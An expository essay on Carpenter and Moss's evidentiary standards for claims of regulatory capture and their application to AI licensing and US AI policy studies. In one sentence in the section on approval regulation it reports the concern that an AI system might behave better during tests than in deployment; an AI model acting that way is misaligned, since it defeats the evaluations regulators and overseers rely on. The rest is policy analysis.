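# Carpenter's evidentiary standards for regulatory capture and their use in AI policy

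## What a claim of capture has to show

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry it governs at the public's expense because the industry worked to bring that about. American political scientists developed the idea in the 1950s to describe commissions that seemed to favor the companies they oversaw more and more, and Chicago school economists turned it into a general theory in the 1970s. The term is now common in politics, where critics apply it to bank supervision, oil drilling, drug approval and, more recently, AI regulation. Anyone who calls an agency captured needs evidence both that its decisions were bad and that the industry's influence caused them.

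In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the Harvard historian of economic policy David Moss argue that claims of capture usually lack evidence. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, they noticed dozens, perhaps hundreds, of such claims from both left and right, with little solid support. The usual grounds were that staff had moved between the regulator and the industry, that officials had socialized with managers, or that a decision had benefited certain firms. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbors heard a son quarrel bitterly with his father a few days before the father was killed. The quarrel gives the police reason to suspect the son, but a court should not convict him on that alone.

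Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, calls the evidentiary standards of the scholarly literature on capture "rather low." George Stigler, the Chicago economist whose 1971 article founded the economic theory of capture, advised researchers to deduce a policy's purposes from its effects, and many did. Several generations of studies found that regulators' decisions correlate with what industry wanted, but few could show that capture produced the correlation. The regulator might have been representing a constituency, giving reasonable weight to some other feature of the firms, or pursuing a public interest that happened to coincide with the firms' interests. This problem is called observational equivalence, because capture and neutral regulation can produce the same observed facts.

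In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision and that, as it aged, it would increasingly take the railroads' view. Later writers often quoted his letter as proof that the first national regulatory agencies were captured. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. It is not evidence of how the commission went on to behave.

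### The three standards

For Carpenter and Moss, regulation is captured when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, causes it to be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests. This can happen in the law as written or in how officials apply it. They derive three standards from this definition. A claimant should offer a defeasible model of the public interest (a public-interest baseline), show that policy shifted away from it and toward industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. An argument that meets all three reaches what they call the gold standard. If one is missing, the claimant should say carefully what the remaining evidence does establish.

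Carpenter and Moss say the account of the public interest must be "defeasible" in two senses. It must be capable of being false, which rules out tautologies such as "the public interest is whatever industry opposes." It must also be open to defeat by argument, because a claim about the common good is partly a claim about values and nobody can make it with certainty. They do not prescribe its content. A claimant may, for example, measure the public interest by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or by a calculation from welfare economics, provided they state the measure and defend it.

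*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) describes a lawsuit that shows how a claim can fail at this point. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant Citibank's late fees were bound only by the rules of South Dakota, where it had placed its card subsidiary. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. The rule looks like capture to anyone whose baseline is the protection that state law gave consumers. But a defender of the rule can answer that sparing banks fifty different sets of fee restrictions lowers the cost of credit for everyone, and Kwak, a severe critic of the financial industry, concedes that this argument is plausible. He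 also warns that because policies have uncertain outcomes, a bad result does not show that a policy was bad given what people could have known at the time.

A rival account does not by itself defeat a claim of capture. Engstrom observes in *Corralling Capture* that someone can frame almost any policy in public-interest terms, so no claim would survive if a rival framing were enough. The standard requires the claimant to put forward an account and argue for it, and the claim fails only if the rival account is better. Some conduct is very hard to defend. Kwak gives the example of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital infusion so that it looked sounder than it was and escaped restrictions from another regulator.

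To show that policy shifted, the claimant needs to establish where it started and which way it moved. The shift may be in a statute, an agency's rules or enforcement; the review *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* credits Carpenter's chapter with separate indicators for "statutory" and "agency" capture. Enforcement can shift even when the law doesn't change. A 1994 act of Congress to protect home borrowers applied to certain types of mortgage, whoever the lender was, but the Federal Reserve later declined to examine mortgage lenders that were not banks. Kwak reads that decision as contrary to the act's intent. A claim fails if the policy never moved or if it moved toward the baseline. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades its regulator to adopt a rule costing billions of dollars instead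 of a first draft that would have cost tens of billions. If the draft's benefits justified its costs, the industry pulled policy away from the public interest, even though it still pays billions, but if the draft's costs were grossly out of proportion, the lobbying may have done the public no harm. A single weakened rule also doesn't meet the definition, which requires a repeated pattern, though nobody has settled how many instances make a pattern.

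Most accusations of capture skip intent and action. Carpenter and Moss don't accept motive as a substitute, since nearly every regulated firm has a motive to bend the rules in its favor. They don't accept benefit either, since an industry can also gain from bureaucratic drift, coincidence, mistakes or sound regulation. Their standard requires evidence that firms sought the particular shift in policy and that their actions could have produced it. Correspondence in which firms ask for a change, followed by an agency's reversal of its own earlier position on the terms they asked for, would be strong evidence. Evidence that the agency had already decided, or that voters and legislators were pressing for the same thing, would weaken or defeat the claim. Coglianese notes in The Regulatory Review that an observer can see lobbying but not influence. Influence is the difference between what the regulator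 did and what it would have done without the lobbying, which never happened. Carpenter and Moss allow for this by asking for a plausible cause of an appreciable part of the shift, rather than proof that industry caused all of it.

Their wording is ambiguous about intent. In discussing the definition, they require firms to push regulation "actively and knowingly" away from the public interest. Read literally, this would exclude any company that sincerely believed its proposal was good for the country, as many do. Under the standard as printed, a firm need only have intended the policy shift. That reading is more workable because an outsider can sometimes document what a firm asked for but can rarely document what it privately believed about the common good.

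### Kinds of capture

The older theorists worried about entry-barrier capture, in which regulation shields established firms from competitors. The standard example is a licensing rule that newcomers cannot afford to satisfy. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which industry pressure weakens, delays or removes regulation that would serve the public. They think it has been the more common danger in recent decades, citing rulings of the 1990s and early 2000s in which two federal banking agencies exempted the institutions they supervised from state mortgage laws. They add that deregulation by a legislature is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters have had repeated chances to approve or punish it.

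Cultural capture is a means of influence that can in principle lead to either result. Kwak uses the term for influence through shared and mostly unspoken assumptions about the world. He says regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they regard as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social networks. His evidence comes largely from experiments. In one, participants gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders, even though the groups existed only for the experiment. He adds that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010, so regulators and lobbyists were often the same people at different points in their careers. This evidence makes the mechanism believable in general, but it does not establish that cultural capture decided any particular rule.

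Carpenter and Moss hold all of these claims to the same three standards. A rule that blocks competitors may still protect the public, and a repeal that saves firms money may be sensible, so the claimant needs a baseline in both cases. Claims of cultural capture need the standards most, because officials' opinions shift for many reasons. If every shift that suited business counted as capture, the word would cover ordinary persuasion. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask whether the change harmed the public and whether firms deliberately tried to shape the intellectual climate for their own benefit.

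### Weak and strong capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence lowers the net benefit of a regulation but leaves the public better off with it than without it. Under strong capture the public would do better with no regulation, or with a wholesale replacement. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the volume's closing chapter, put this into a simple formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. Let η be a cutoff, the least net benefit at which the regulation is still preferable to the alternative. Capture is strong when

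B − K − C < η

and weak when the left-hand side stays at or above η. Suppose B = 100, K = 60 and η = 0. Without capture the regulation yields a net benefit of 40. A loss of C = 20 leaves 20, so capture is weak; a loss of C = 45 leaves −5, so capture is strong. The dividing line is C = B − K − η, here 40.

The size of C does not settle the matter by itself. Moss and Carpenter call capture pervasive when C is large and limited when it is small, and keep that distinction apart from strong and weak, as some invented figures make clear:

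| Benefits B | Costs K | Loss from capture C | B − K − C, with η = 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | weak |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | −5 | strong |
| 200 | 60 | 45 | 95 | weak |
| 65 | 60 | 10 | −5 | strong |

The more valuable a regulation is, the more industry influence it can absorb and still be worth having. Whether capture is strong also depends on η. Setting η to zero compares the regulation with having none. If a realistic replacement would yield a net benefit of 25, then η is 25, and the loss of 20 in the first row counts as strong capture, because the remaining benefit of 20 is less than the replacement's.

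The distinction matters mainly for remedies. Stigler and his followers tended to treat a finding of capture as a reason to deregulate. Under this scheme, only strong capture justifies deregulation, and not always, because the remedy for a regulator that industry has made ineffective may be a better regulator. Moss and Carpenter suspect that some weak capture exists nearly everywhere and that strong capture is rare. Nobody has measured B, K and C for enough agencies to confirm this, and the formula is more useful for keeping the questions separate than for calculating an answer.

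### Objections to the standards

The political scientist Philip Wallach thinks Carpenter and Moss's standard is too high to be useful. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, he calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" and observes that they can hardly name a case that meets it. Their closest example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished federal agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. Critics widely argued that its restrictions failed the public, and in Senate hearings in 1975 a Justice Department official said that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favor the companies they regulated. Even so, Carpenter and Moss say in a footnote that proof of the airlines' own intent and action "remains elusive."

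Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may lead scholars to under-diagnose capture, but they defend the requirement because they think over-diagnosis is far more common. Chapters in their volume on radio licensing in 1927 and offshore drilling before 2010 give them some support, finding that familiar accusations of capture were mistaken or overstated. But re-examining famous accusations can reveal only false alarms, not how often capture goes unnoticed, and industries that influence regulators quietly will leave the least evidence. A better defense is that the standards govern only what a scholar may assert. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to act on inconclusive evidence, and a legislature can sensibly require agencies to publish their meetings with lobbyists without first proving that any agency is captured.

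Wallach also charges that contributors to the volume ignore the definition. He cites a chapter by Susan Webb Yackee on transportation rules, which infers capture from an industry's heavy participation and consistent influence without identifying any public interest that the rules harmed. He says her data cannot distinguish illegitimate capture from businesses "winning arguments legitimately." He also cites a chapter that treats opposition to federal tobacco regulation in the 1990s as a product of capture, although many people had other reasons to think that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was exceeding its powers. These failures to apply the standards don't discredit the standards themselves, but they do support Wallach's larger suspicion that "capture" lets people accuse opponents of bad faith in the language of social science. Yackee (2022) later took up a version of that suspicion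 herself in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*. Drawing on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents, she argues that those who lose a policy fight often apply the label differently from those who win.

Richard Posner, the judge and legal scholar, would go further and retire the term. Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, reserves it for firms that subvert an agency, as if they had defeated it in war. He excludes laws that the legislature wrote from the start to protect an industry, because the firms had nothing to conquer. He adds that regulation has changed. Agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency oversee many industries at once, and firms mostly want weaker rules from them and have little hope of using them against competitors. Moss and Carpenter agree about the change but keep the word, because their definition covers the weakening of rules and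 applies to statutes as well as agencies. The choice of term matters little as long as a claimant specifies which kind of capture is at issue, because evidence about an agency's conduct does not show that a legislature was captured, or the reverse.

Cultural capture is harder to show because the intent may be missing or impossible to prove. Kwak acknowledges that what he describes is not necessarily capture in the volume's strict sense, and that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it determined the outcome. People form their beliefs for several reasons at once, and the experiments that could isolate one of them are impractical inside a government agency. He argues that it still deserves attention, because a system that guards only against bribery and similar influence leaves every other channel open. Engstrom replies that cultural capture starts to look like the marketplace of ideas,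 in which some ideas win and some lose. Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, sides with Kwak and develops a cultural framework from an ethnographic study of digital trade provisions in international agreements. Such fieldwork is probably the best hope of documenting intent, because the researcher can watch how people promote an idea as well as who ends up believing it. Without such a record, the evidence supports a finding of cultural influence, but not of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. That influence may still be reason enough to change how an agency takes advice.

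### Statutory intent as a baseline

Carpenter returned to measurement in a 2016 essay for The Regulatory Review's series *Rooting Out Regulatory Capture*. He proposes a more definite baseline, the public interest as Congress has expressed it in statutes that the president signed and the courts upheld when challenged. Capture then occurs when special interests shape policy to advance industry's aims over statutory intent. He also suggests an executive order with clear criteria, so that reviewers could score agencies against an accepted capture "index." He reasons that officials might respond to this kind of review because they already respond to reviews of procedural fairness and of costs and benefits.

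The proposal makes the first standard much easier to meet, because an analyst can read a statute and courts routinely compare agency decisions with statutes. But if an industry captured the legislature and wrote its wishes into the law, an agency that faithfully carried out that law would not count as captured. Where no statute yet covers an activity, the analyst must again argue for a baseline. The essay also uses "strong" in a different sense from the formula, for cases in which industry effectively writes and carries out the policy. That sense is closer to what the 2014 volume calls pervasive capture, and anyone building an index would have to choose between the two senses.

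It is also unclear who would do the scoring, and Carpenter finds a problem with each candidate. Courts are poorly suited to judging how much influence an industry has had. Cost-benefit analysts can show that a rule is inefficient, but that is different from showing capture. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have the investigative powers to trace industry pressure but may already have too much to do. Universities take money from both corporations and government. In the same series in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese noted that no index of captured agencies existed and that scholars had no accepted unit for measuring the bias it would record.

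## Why benefit to industry does not prove capture: models and statistics

Many diagnoses of capture rest solely on the inference that firms which benefit from a regulation must have obtained it. George Stigler's advice to deduce a policy's purposes from its effects made this inference a rule of method. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) opens by quoting a 1975 note in which Stigler told researchers to look closely at who gains and who loses from a policy, and by how much, since its announced goals may have little to do with its results.

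The economist W. Kip Viscusi reasoned this way in 1992 about the federal workplace standard for cotton dust. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes to the standard. Viscusi wrote that "presumably" they had come to value it because newcomers would have to bear the same capital costs. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule can survive unopposed for other reasons, such as inertia, broad public support, or a legislative process that gives opponents of a change many chances to block it. Firms that have already paid for the equipment also have less to gain from repeal, whether or not newcomers threaten them. Viscusi may have been right about the textile firms, but he presumed their intent instead of documenting it.

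Statistical studies often inferred capture from benefit in the same way. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace safety and environmental regulation weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in Southern states, and they concluded that regulation had become "a predatory device." They rejected the objection that these unequal effects might be innocent by-products, citing enforcement that, in their view, widened the disparity unnecessarily, and Congress's lack of interest in reform. Uneven enforcement is relevant evidence, but congressional inaction, like the survival of the cotton-dust standard, has many possible causes. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners, and for organizations that represent them, is almost certain to find both.

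### How a neutral regulator can favor established firms

Carpenter tested Stigler's rule with a mathematical model of a regulator that no firm has captured, and found that larger and older firms would still do better than their rivals. He built the model around drug approval by the FDA, though he thinks it also fits licenses, permits and grants.

The regulator must decide when to approve a product without knowing how dangerous it is. Call the danger μ, the rate at which the product harms its users. Trials provide noisy evidence of it:

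X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t, and σ sets the amount of noise. A dangerous drug causes more harm on average, but a safe one can have an unlucky run of patients. The regulator begins with a rough expectation of the danger and an uncertainty about it, expressed as a variance s. It then revises both as results arrive. After time t its remaining uncertainty is

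S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

which shrinks as the trials go on, and shrinks more slowly when they are noisy.

Approval brings the regulator a political payoff, A, because patients want the drug. It also puts the regulator's reputation at risk. Carpenter assumes that a recall cannot repair the damage, since by then observers will have concluded that the agency made a bad decision. If the regulator knew the drug's danger, μ, exactly, it would approve any drug with μ below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. But it has to estimate μ, and approving now means giving up the chance to learn more first. It therefore waits until its estimate falls below δA by a margin equal to the value of waiting. That margin narrows as evidence accumulates.

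Firms with many past applications benefit because the regulator knows them better. Carpenter assumes that some firms make more dangerous products than others and that the regulator learns about each firm from its earlier products. If the regulator's uncertainty about an unknown firm is 1, its uncertainty about a firm with M approved products and none under review is 1/(1 + M). Less uncertainty means less reason to wait, so the familiar firm can expect quicker approval. Large firms submit more products, so they become familiar sooner. This advantage can outweigh a poor safety record if the record is not too bad and approval comes early in the review.

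Early entrants to a market benefit for a different reason. Carpenter assumes that patients press for new drugs only until they have one that works for them. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures half of the patients who take it. The first drug could help 5,000 people. The second could help only half of the remaining 5,000, so the political benefit of approving it is smaller and its expected review is longer. Even a second drug that cured 80 percent would help only 4,000 more people. Leaving aside any other drugs in development, it would wait longer than the first despite being better and no more dangerous. The pattern reverses if the first drug is poor enough. If the first cures 10 percent and the regulator firmly expects the second to cure 90 percent, it will review the second faster. Large companies often enter new markets first, as they did with drugs for AIDS and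 erectile dysfunction, so they get most of this advantage too. They can also survive a long review better than a start-up with no revenue yet.

Actual approval data look much like this. The political scientist Mary Olson found that between 1990 and 1992 the FDA was quicker to approve drugs from firms with more employees and more applications, and in 1995 the General Accounting Office also found shorter reviews for firms that submitted more applications. Under Stigler's rule these findings are evidence of capture. But Carpenter's neutral regulator would produce them too, so this evidence cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Carpenter does not conclude that the FDA was free of capture. Adding political clout to his model increases the advantage of early entrants, so industry influence and neutral learning could both affect the same agency's decisions.

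### A hypothetical AI license

A hypothetical licensing regime for AI could produce the same pattern. The White House's executive order on frontier AI did not formally create an "FDA for AI," although the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the evaluations conducted under the order may have created one in practice.

Suppose developers need a license for each new model, and two developers apply on the same day. One is a newcomer and the other already has nine licensed models. The regulator expects both new models to have a danger of 5, and the test results match this exactly. Let δA be 5.5, the variance among models be 1, and σ² be 4, with time in months. For simplicity, let the value of waiting equal the remaining uncertainty S(t), so the regulator grants a license once S(t) falls to 0.5.

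| Months of testing | Uncertainty about the newcomer's model | Uncertainty about the known developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The known developer gets its license after about 4.4 months and the newcomer after 6, although their models are equally safe and neither company has lobbied anyone. Noisier tests would widen the gap. Doubling σ² doubles both waits, to about 8.7 and 12 months. If the regulator instead began by expecting models to be too dangerous to license, the newcomer could get its license first in this simplified version, because a regulator gives more weight to a firm's test results when it knows little about the firm.

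A researcher with more data than the approval dates could try to separate learning from capture. Carpenter suggests comparing firms of different sizes while holding constant the number of products each has previously submitted. If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, most of that advantage should disappear in this comparison. He also expects a firm's safety reputation to affect its approvals, which capture theory does not predict. Finally, he expects the early entrant's advantage to depend on how well patients, rather than producers, are organized.

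Carpenter prefers to read familiarity as learning rather than "coziness," but a count of past submissions measures both. A firm that has applied many times has also spent many hours with the agency's staff, and such contact is one of the ways cultural capture is supposed to work. Evidence that approvals slow down after a firm's products cause harm would support his reading more clearly. The model also takes the approval requirement as given. It can explain why a neutral agency would favor established firms under a licensing law, but it cannot show whether those firms persuaded the legislature to pass the law.

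### Separating industry influence from other causes

In Carpenter and Moss's edited volume, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer examine mine safety in the United States, where new legislation tends to follow accidents that make the news. Critics attribute this pattern to capture. They say the industry dominates the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which neglects prevention until a disaster forces it to resist the industry for a while. As Wallach recounts, Gordon and Hafer explain it instead as "conditional forbearance." In their account, the agency has to balance competing values amid a constant struggle between mining companies and unions. It favors the companies more under Republican administrations and moves away from them after an accident that shocks the public.

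Researchers can test this explanation. Enforcement should change with the president if the agency follows its political leaders, but change little if mining companies dictate it. A finding that enforcement changes with the president would also complicate the public-interest baseline, because voters who elect a pro-business government have arguably approved some leniency toward business. It would not rule out industry influence, since companies can work through politicians. Carpenter and Moss cite an earlier paper by Gordon and Hafer among studies of how firms can deter a well-meaning regulator by threatening political or legal retaliation. Such threats may work better when the president is sympathetic to the firms. Similarly, if a new administration relaxed AI rules after an election, the timing would suggest that political leadership was responsible, but a researcher would still need to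 find out what AI companies had asked the candidates to do.

Susan Webb Yackee's *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013) looks more directly at how lobbying affects rules. She defines capture as control of an agency's policy decisions by a group of outside individuals or organizations. She treats influence as necessary for capture but not sufficient, and devises a two-part test to tell influence from control, which she applies to a sample of Department of Transportation rules issued between 2002 and 2005. In Wallach's summary of the test, heavy participation and consistent influence amount to control when they seem to run against what other political actors want.

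Her test improves on Stigler's rule because it examines what firms did and whether the agency responded, rather than only who benefited. But, as Wallach objects, the same data would appear if businesses had simply won the argument. Suppose carmakers submit most of the comments on a proposed braking standard, consumer groups oppose them, and the department extends the deadline as the carmakers asked. The department may have given in to pressure, or the carmakers' engineers may have shown that nobody could build the parts in time. Counts of comments and changes would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to read the engineers' evidence, check whether the department verified it, and judge the extension against a public-interest baseline. Without that baseline, Yackee's findings can support even a strong claim of industry influence, but they don't show that the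 rules harmed the public.

### Theoretical arguments about AI regulation

Carpenter has since considered whether approval regulation would suit AI. A preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), lists among its opening questions whether approval regulation carries "genuine risks of capture" and how those risks might evolve with frontier AI. The published paper, *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell 2024), examines a system in which developers of the most advanced models would have to test them and then get a regulator's permission to proceed. It does not discuss regulatory capture, and its main doubts are about enforcement and the measurement of risk.

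Carpenter and Ezell observe that a company with good standing before the regulator can expect a better chance of approval and a shorter wait, which agrees with the 2004 model. They also suggest, though they admit it is unproven, that approval regulation may be feasible only where a few firms dominate an industry, because the regulator can then see who is developing what. Large companies are better able to meet heavy reporting requirements, and the cost of computing power may keep the number of leading developers small in any case. Market concentration under an AI licensing system might therefore be a result of capture, but it might equally be a result of computing costs or a condition that made licensing workable.

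Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about measurement also limit how far the 2004 model applies to AI. Drug regulators know to look for particular harms, such as liver damage, and can count them in large samples of patients. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, and that an AI system might behave better during tests than in use. An AI regulator could not simply watch X(t) accumulate. It might rely even more on what it knew about the developer, but that conclusion does not follow from the 2004 model, which assumes that testing will eventually reveal the danger.

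Others argue from theory that AI regulation is likely to be captured. In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to powerful incumbents, who could exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and describes the harms and injustices that could follow. Incumbents' potential advantage gives them a motive, and legislators have reason to be careful when a large developer endorses a safety rule, but this risk does not show that capture has occurred. A critic who wanted to show that would find it especially hard to establish the public-interest baseline, because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. An expensive testing requirement could both protect the public and burden newcomers, and whether the burden is excessive depends on the size of a danger that nobody can yet measure well.

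Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, uses the risk of capture to argue against a central AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) starts from public choice economics, which studies the incentives of the individuals who make and enforce rules. Regulated firms know more than their regulators about complex technology, so regulators find it hard not to defer to them. Ball adds, citing Carpenter and Moss's volume, that capture can grow out of ordinary contact between officials and firms, without any corruption. Yet he concedes that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition." He worries at least as much about other interests that AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry. A central regulator would give them one place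 to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work.

Ball shows a risk of capture and several motives for it, but he cannot present an actual case because the agency he discusses does not exist. His concession weakens the case for expecting entry-barrier capture by AI companies, though their past restraint is limited evidence of how they will respond to a new kind of regulation. The professions he describes could in principle capture a regulator under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which allows for capture by interests other than the regulated industry. But an organization that lobbies against AI competitors may still be right that some outputs need a human check, and showing otherwise would require an argument about the particular rule.

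He proposes to have private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball expects competition among certifiers to reduce the problems of a single regulator, though only imperfectly. But private certifiers would also know less than the developers, and they would have an added reason to please them if developers could switch certifiers. Ball recognizes the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. A fair comparison would require estimates of how much industry would influence each arrangement and how well each would protect the public despite that influence, and theory alone can't provide them.

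Carpenter and Moss warn against moving quickly from suspecting capture to removing regulation. Their example is a 2002 study in which the economist Simeon Djankov and colleagues compared countries' rules for starting a business. Djankov and colleagues assumed that such rules either served the public interest or were the product of capture, and concluded from aggregate data that the rules brought no visible social benefit. Djankov and his World Bank colleagues then set up a program that urged governments around the world to loosen these rules. Carpenter and Moss object that the study ignored cases in between, such as weak capture.

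This criticism applies only partly to Ball. He wants a different form of oversight rather than none, and he has other reasons to doubt a central regulator, including government's slow adoption of technology and Congress's failure to fund the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. The criticism applies more directly to Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*. Citing Stigler, he predicts that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them, and he recommends that legislators mostly leave AI to general laws on matters such as fraud, contracts and injury. He also argues for restraint because legislators cannot foresee how technology will develop. But his prediction of capture does little to support having fewer AI laws unless he also shows that the capture would be strong. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*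 worried mainly that capture would leave AI regulation missing, weak or lopsided, and passing fewer laws would not prevent that.

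## What interviews and news coverage show about AI policy

The experts who feared missing or weak regulation took part in the first detailed study of capture in US AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They had reviewed 120 earlier articles that touched on the subject and found that most offered only a brief warning. The researchers wanted to learn which outcomes might count as capture and how companies were trying to achieve them. Their findings describe the situation in January and February 2024, when they held the interviews and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI (systems with many different uses).

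### A definition without intent

Wei and his co-authors adapted their definition of capture from Carpenter and two other scholars. They define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and "results from industry influence exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms." This leaves out two of Carpenter and Moss's requirements, industry intent and a repeated pattern. The summary of the longer preprint partly restores intent, with companies exerting influence "to achieve that policy outcome," but the published definition omits those words.

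Omitting intent matters when a company influences a rule without trying to. Suppose an agency asks a developer for test data, misreads it and writes a rule that is too weak. The rule harms the public and results from information that industry supplied, so it could count as capture under the adapted definition. It would not under Carpenter and Moss's, because the developer never sought a weaker rule. Omitting intent also makes it easier to include cultural capture. However, the adapted definition requires more than a plausible cause, because the outcome has to result from industry influence.

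### What the experts reported

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, one of them with a group. They found their experts through professional lists, web searches and referrals. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer. The rest worked in universities, research organizations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, which excluded the people who knew most about those companies' intentions.

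Wei showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Agenda-setting, which means steering policymakers toward some problems and solutions and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who may then influence policymakers, came up in 10. These counts reflect which kinds of influence the experts had noticed or thought important. The table probably prompted some of the answers, and later interviewees saw a fuller version because Wei added examples and mechanisms as the interviews went on.

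One interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. This is evidence of unusual access, but showing capture would also require identifying something that Microsoft obtained through it.

Only three interviewees discussed companies' use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. A think-tank executive said that developers were not seeking protection from competitors because they had not yet commercialized their products successfully. An economist thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. The executive's reason would no longer apply once the products sold well, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether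 companies have since sought entry-barrier capture.

Interviewees also disagreed about why companies sometimes supported regulation. A policy analyst thought some might sincerely want to put public health and safety first. The former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that their competitors would have to do it too. Both explanations fit the companies' public statements, and neither expert could determine the companies' motives from outside.

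Most interviewees did not believe that US policy was already captured, although many worried about how much influence industry had. Wei and colleagues give no count for this finding, and their prepared questions did not ask about it directly. But Yackee's FDA study makes the finding more credible. In that study, the losing groups were more likely to allege capture, even when she gave every group the same definition of it. Many of Wei's interviewees feared weak regulation when there was very little regulation of any kind. If they shared this bias, they would have been inclined to call the policy captured, but most did not. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that the policy was captured.

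Interviews like these can provide evidence of industry action, because some of the experts had seen lobbying firsthand. The interviews could not show a policy shift, because Wei asked about AI policy in general and did not follow any rule from its first draft to its final text. The experts most feared an absence of regulation, which is particularly hard to fit to this standard because a law that does not exist has no earlier version to compare it with. Someone claiming capture would need to point to something like a bill that had a realistic chance of passing until companies worked to stop it.

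### Disagreement about the public interest

When Wei asked what AI regulation should achieve, the interviewees named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and beneficial use in seven. The other goals, including fairness, innovation, community empowerment, competitiveness and legal certainty, each came up in four or fewer.

The near-agreement on preventing harm does not extend to which harms matter. One AI ethics researcher complained that attention to text and image generation let people ignore the technology's use in policing, surveillance and war. Suppose Congress required developers to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, but did nothing about biased hiring software. Someone who worries most about catastrophes would think the law protected the public, while someone who worries most about discrimination might think the industry had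 diverted legislators from the harm it was already doing.

Wei and colleagues do not decide which outcomes are "properly" capture, because the goals of AI regulation are contested and sometimes conflict. Yet one of the possible outcomes of capture they list is regulation that emphasizes some goals too much and others too little. Without an argument about how to rank the goals, almost any AI law would fit that description from somebody's point of view.

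Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, cite a British survey in which 72 percent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. They argue that the protective aims of laws such as the EU AI Act reflect what the public wants. But a survey is closer to what Carpenter and Moss call a short-run expression of interest than to the repeated decisions of democratic majorities. A general wish for stronger regulation also doesn't show which rules people would accept or what they would give up for them.

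A claimant can still meet the first standard, because it requires defending an account of the public interest, not winning everyone's agreement to it. A researcher could also judge the same policy against several accounts, perhaps one that prioritizes safety and another that prioritizes innovation. A change that made the policy worse under both would support a claim of capture despite the disagreement. If the change made the policy worse under only one, the researcher would have to argue for that account.

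### Counting mechanisms in the news

Birhane and colleagues studied capture mainly through press reports. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement such as the revolving door, market influence, "elusion" of the law, and influence over knowledge and public discourse. They counted 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

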